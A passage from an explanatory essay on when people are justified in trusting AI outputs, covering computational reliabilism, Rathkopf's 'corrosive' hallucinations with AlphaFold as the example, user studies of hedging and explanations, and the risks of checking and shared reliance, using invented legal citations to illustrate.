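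Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject that requirement. Their view, which they call computational reliabilism, is that a researcher is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. They borrow an example from Alvin Goldman, who first developed reliabilism. A bad espresso machine makes a good espresso only by luck, but a reliable one that makes a good espresso will probably make another, and the customer can expect this without understanding the machine.

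They add a demand that Goldman's version leaves out. A researcher who claims that a simulation is reliable must be able to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable as well. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons, and the first of them, verification and validation, has two parts. They had simulations in mind, but the sources can also be tried on a general chatbot:

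| Source of reliability | For a simulation | For a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The program correctly solves its equations | No equations define a true answer |
| Validation | Results match measurements | Benchmarks, for the kinds of question they cover |
| Robustness | Differently built models agree | Chatbots often agree because they learned from the same text |
| History of use | Past successes and failures | Available, but for versions that soon disappear |
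| Expert knowledge | Specialists judge the model and its results | Specialists can judge answers in their own fields |

Durán and Formanek describe an example of robustness, a comparison of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One tracked simulated individuals and the other tracked movement between populations. Because the simulations work so differently, agreement between them is some evidence that their results are right. The chatbots that agreed about bixonimania were not independent in this way, so their agreement gave less reason to believe them.

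So the defence applies to chatbots only in part. Durán and Formanek say much of their account can extend to other uses of computers if the right methods for establishing reliability are in place. Those methods are in place for chatbots only on some kinds of question.

### Hallucinations that scientists can plan for

Rathkopf thinks a track record alone is a precarious basis for trust, because a model that has done well so far may fail on something new. He asks instead which hallucinations would damage science if nobody caught them. He calls a hallucination "corrosive" if it changes what people conclude or decide, without being a deliberate simplification like a frictionless plane, and if researchers have no known way of telling when such errors are more or less likely.

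His main example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 3 can predict a plausible but false one for them, which could badly mislead a biologist. But the program also gives each part of its prediction a confidence score, which it learned to do by training on structures that scientists had measured in experiments. Shapeless stretches tend to get low scores and appear on screen as loose strands beside the compact, folded parts, so a biologist knows where not to trust the picture. Training also penalises physically impossible predictions, such as atoms too close together.

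A simpler safeguard would be to throw out any output that looks unlike the training data. Rathkopf describes an experiment on artificial data in which such a filter removed 95% of hallucinations. He objects that in real research the filter would also remove discoveries, since a new structure would look unlike the training data too.

The philosopher Ramón Alvarado has argued that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, and that nobody can trace a neural network's errors to particular steps. Rathkopf replies, in a revised version of his paper, that it is enough to know the conditions under which errors occur and to know the subject well enough to filter the results. On this view, the whole workflow, including the filtering, is reliable even though the model still hallucinates. A user can gain knowledge from the workflow without knowing that it is reliable, although building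 it requires considerable knowledge.

AlphaFold also shows how this can go wrong. RPI (2026) reports that AlphaFold 2 and a similar program gave implausible structures for variants of protein sequences because they relied more on statistical patterns than on the physics of folding. Makhatadze, who describes the study, still calls AlphaFold very good, and the version he criticises is older than the one in Rathkopf's example. But biologists could not have planned for this weakness until someone discovered it. Whether a hallucination is corrosive therefore depends on what people have found out so far, which may be incomplete.

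A general chatbot is a harder case than AlphaFold. It usually shows no confidence score beside each sentence, and its users ask about everything, so no single body of theory can filter its answers. Rathkopf accepts that a reliable workflow may be impossible where there is no established knowledge of the subject. Narrower uses can do better. For example, a law firm that lets a chatbot suggest cases and then looks up every one has a workflow in his sense.

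### How readers respond to wording

Most readers have no such workflow and judge an answer by its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well this works with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

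Readers using the models' ordinary explanations and their own knowledge distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task. Much of the information in those probabilities therefore did not reach the readers.

Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. For GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. Across all the models, the average AUROC, which measures how well readers distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

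Overruling the model didn't help participants much either. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The questions were hard, some at professional level, and few participants were experts. A specialist who overrules a model may do far better.

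Readers do respond to hedges, and strongly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening words:

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The reported percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably only about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, though the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be.

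Whether hedging helps depends on where the model hedges. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose hedges matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses whose wording fit that confidence. Readers then told the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than before, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they had no better answer to give when they doubted the model.

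*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers. In another of these experiments, confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell which answers with the same score were wrong.

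Showing people the evidence for a model's claims may not change how much they rely on the model. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. Participants trusted the model less when they used the tool, with a medium-sized effect, but the study found no significant change in how much they relied on the model. The study had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a small change.

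### Does a general warning defeat every answer?

Most people who use chatbots have probably heard by now that chatbots make things up. This is a possible defeater of the kind philosophers call undercutting. If a chatbot says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, having heard this gives the user a reason to doubt that the chatbot's statement is good evidence, but no reason to think the statement is false.

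Knowing that models hallucinate weakens a user's justification for believing an answer, but how much depends on the error rate and on what else the user knows. People know that some public clocks are wrong, but they still learn the time from them because few are. If a third of the clocks in a town were wrong, a visitor who knew this could no longer learn the time from a single one. A user who knows that chatbots hallucinate, but that they hardly ever get capitals wrong, can still learn the capital of Australia from a chatbot. If she asks for a retired surveyor's birthday, she is in a position at least as bad as the visitor's.

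The warning therefore undermines the justification for believing some answers but not others, at least for a reader who can tell the kinds apart. A reader who has heard only that "AI makes mistakes" can't, so for her the warning casts doubt on every answer until she learns more. A notice under every answer saying that the chatbot may be wrong doesn't help her sort them, because it appears under true and false answers alike. Like fluency, it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

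Suppose a model writes a report containing 100 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. A reader can reasonably believe any one of them, but the chance that they are all right is only about 37%, so she should also believe that the report contains a mistake somewhere. Authors who apologise in a preface for the errors that must remain are in the same position, and philosophers still argue about whether such a set of beliefs is rational. In practice, the reader can rely on claims that matter little and check the ones her decision depends on.

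Someone who has never heard of hallucination has no such defeater, so an internalist may count her belief as reasonable. But many philosophers think that information a person ought to have can defeat a belief even if she lacks it. A pensioner using a chatbot for the first time has a decent excuse for not knowing about hallucination, but a professional whose colleagues have been discussing it for three years does not.

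### Stakes and invented court cases

How much checking a belief needs also depends on what happens if it is wrong. A rough rule for action is to check when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose that looking up a case costs a lawyer $20 of her time, and that citing an invented one would cost her $5,000 in fines and lost work. Assuming that looking it up would catch the error, she should do so if the chance that the case is invented is above 0.4%. The selective chatbot's answers, which are 91% accurate, are far too unreliable for her to use unchecked, though they are fine for a pub quiz.

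Some philosophers hold that higher stakes also raise the standard for knowledge, so the quiz player might know something that the lawyer, with the same evidence, does not. Others say that both know it or neither does, and that the stakes affect only what it is sensible to do. Both groups agree that the lawyer should look up the case.

The lawyer who submitted ChatGPT's invented cases in 2023 was not justified in believing they were real. Invented citations in legal filings are now a standard example of harm from hallucination, as in *New sources of inaccuracy*. The cases had plausible names, quotations and citations, but ChatGPT could produce all of these without a real case. His request may have made the problem worse, because asking for a precedent that supports a particular argument invites a convincing answer whether or not such a precedent exists. The better the case fits, the more suspicious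 a reader should be. Even if ChatGPT had a good record on famous cases, that would have been weak evidence of its accuracy on obscure ones.

The lawyer can find out in minutes whether the case exists by looking it up in a legal database. She also needs to read it, which takes longer, because a model can cite a real case for the opposite of what the court decided. Finally, she has to check whether a later court has overturned it.

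A precise legal citation used to be good evidence that somebody had found the case, because inventing one took effort and could end a career. Now that a chatbot can invent one in seconds, a judge can infer less from a citation, even when the lawyer is careful. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this "persuasion inflation", by analogy with printing money. Careful lawyers bear part of the burden, since their citations now need checking too.

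### When many people rely on the same source

Hila treats justification as something a community shares. A patient can rely on her doctor, who relies on the researcher who ran the trial, as long as somebody in the chain understands the evidence. Hila worries that reliable models take away people's reason to understand things for themselves. Each person who settles for the model's answer may be no worse off, but if the doctor and the researcher do so too, fewer people in the chain could explain why the belief is true or notice when it no longer is.

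Hila concludes that this would leave people's beliefs less justified overall and make them worse at their duties as professionals and citizens. This prediction doesn't follow from reliance alone. Most people who use calculators can't extract square roots by hand, but arithmetic has not suffered, because enough people still understand it and calculators hardly ever fail. The worry is more serious for subjects where models still make errors that only an expert would catch.

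A shared source also changes the pattern of errors. Suppose 1,000 people each ask the same question of a source that is right 91% of the time. If their sources err independently, about 90 people will get a wrong answer, and they will soon find out if they compare answers. If they all use one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 9% chance that everyone is wrong and nobody disagrees. The average person is equally reliable in both cases, but in the second the community loses its usual way of discovering mistakes. Stable errors, such as popular myths and successful hoaxes, can then spread unnoticed and return to the written record when people publish what a model told them.

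*Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* warns of a similar loss of variety in science. If researchers adopt the same tools, the questions and methods that suit those tools may crowd out the rest, leaving a "monoculture" that is less innovative and more vulnerable to error. Researchers could then produce more but understand less, while feeling that they understood more. This too is a warning rather than a measurement.

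Hila proposes responses at three levels: guidance for individual users, norms within institutions, and legal or organisational constraints on the models. Guidance for individuals is probably the weakest, given how many employees say they don't check a model's output. Institutions can do more because they can decide who has to understand what. A court can require lawyers to read every case they cite, however they found it, and a hospital can require anyone who approves a model's recommendation to be able to explain the evidence for it. Such rules use up some of the time the model saved, but they keep people involved who can tell when it is wrong.
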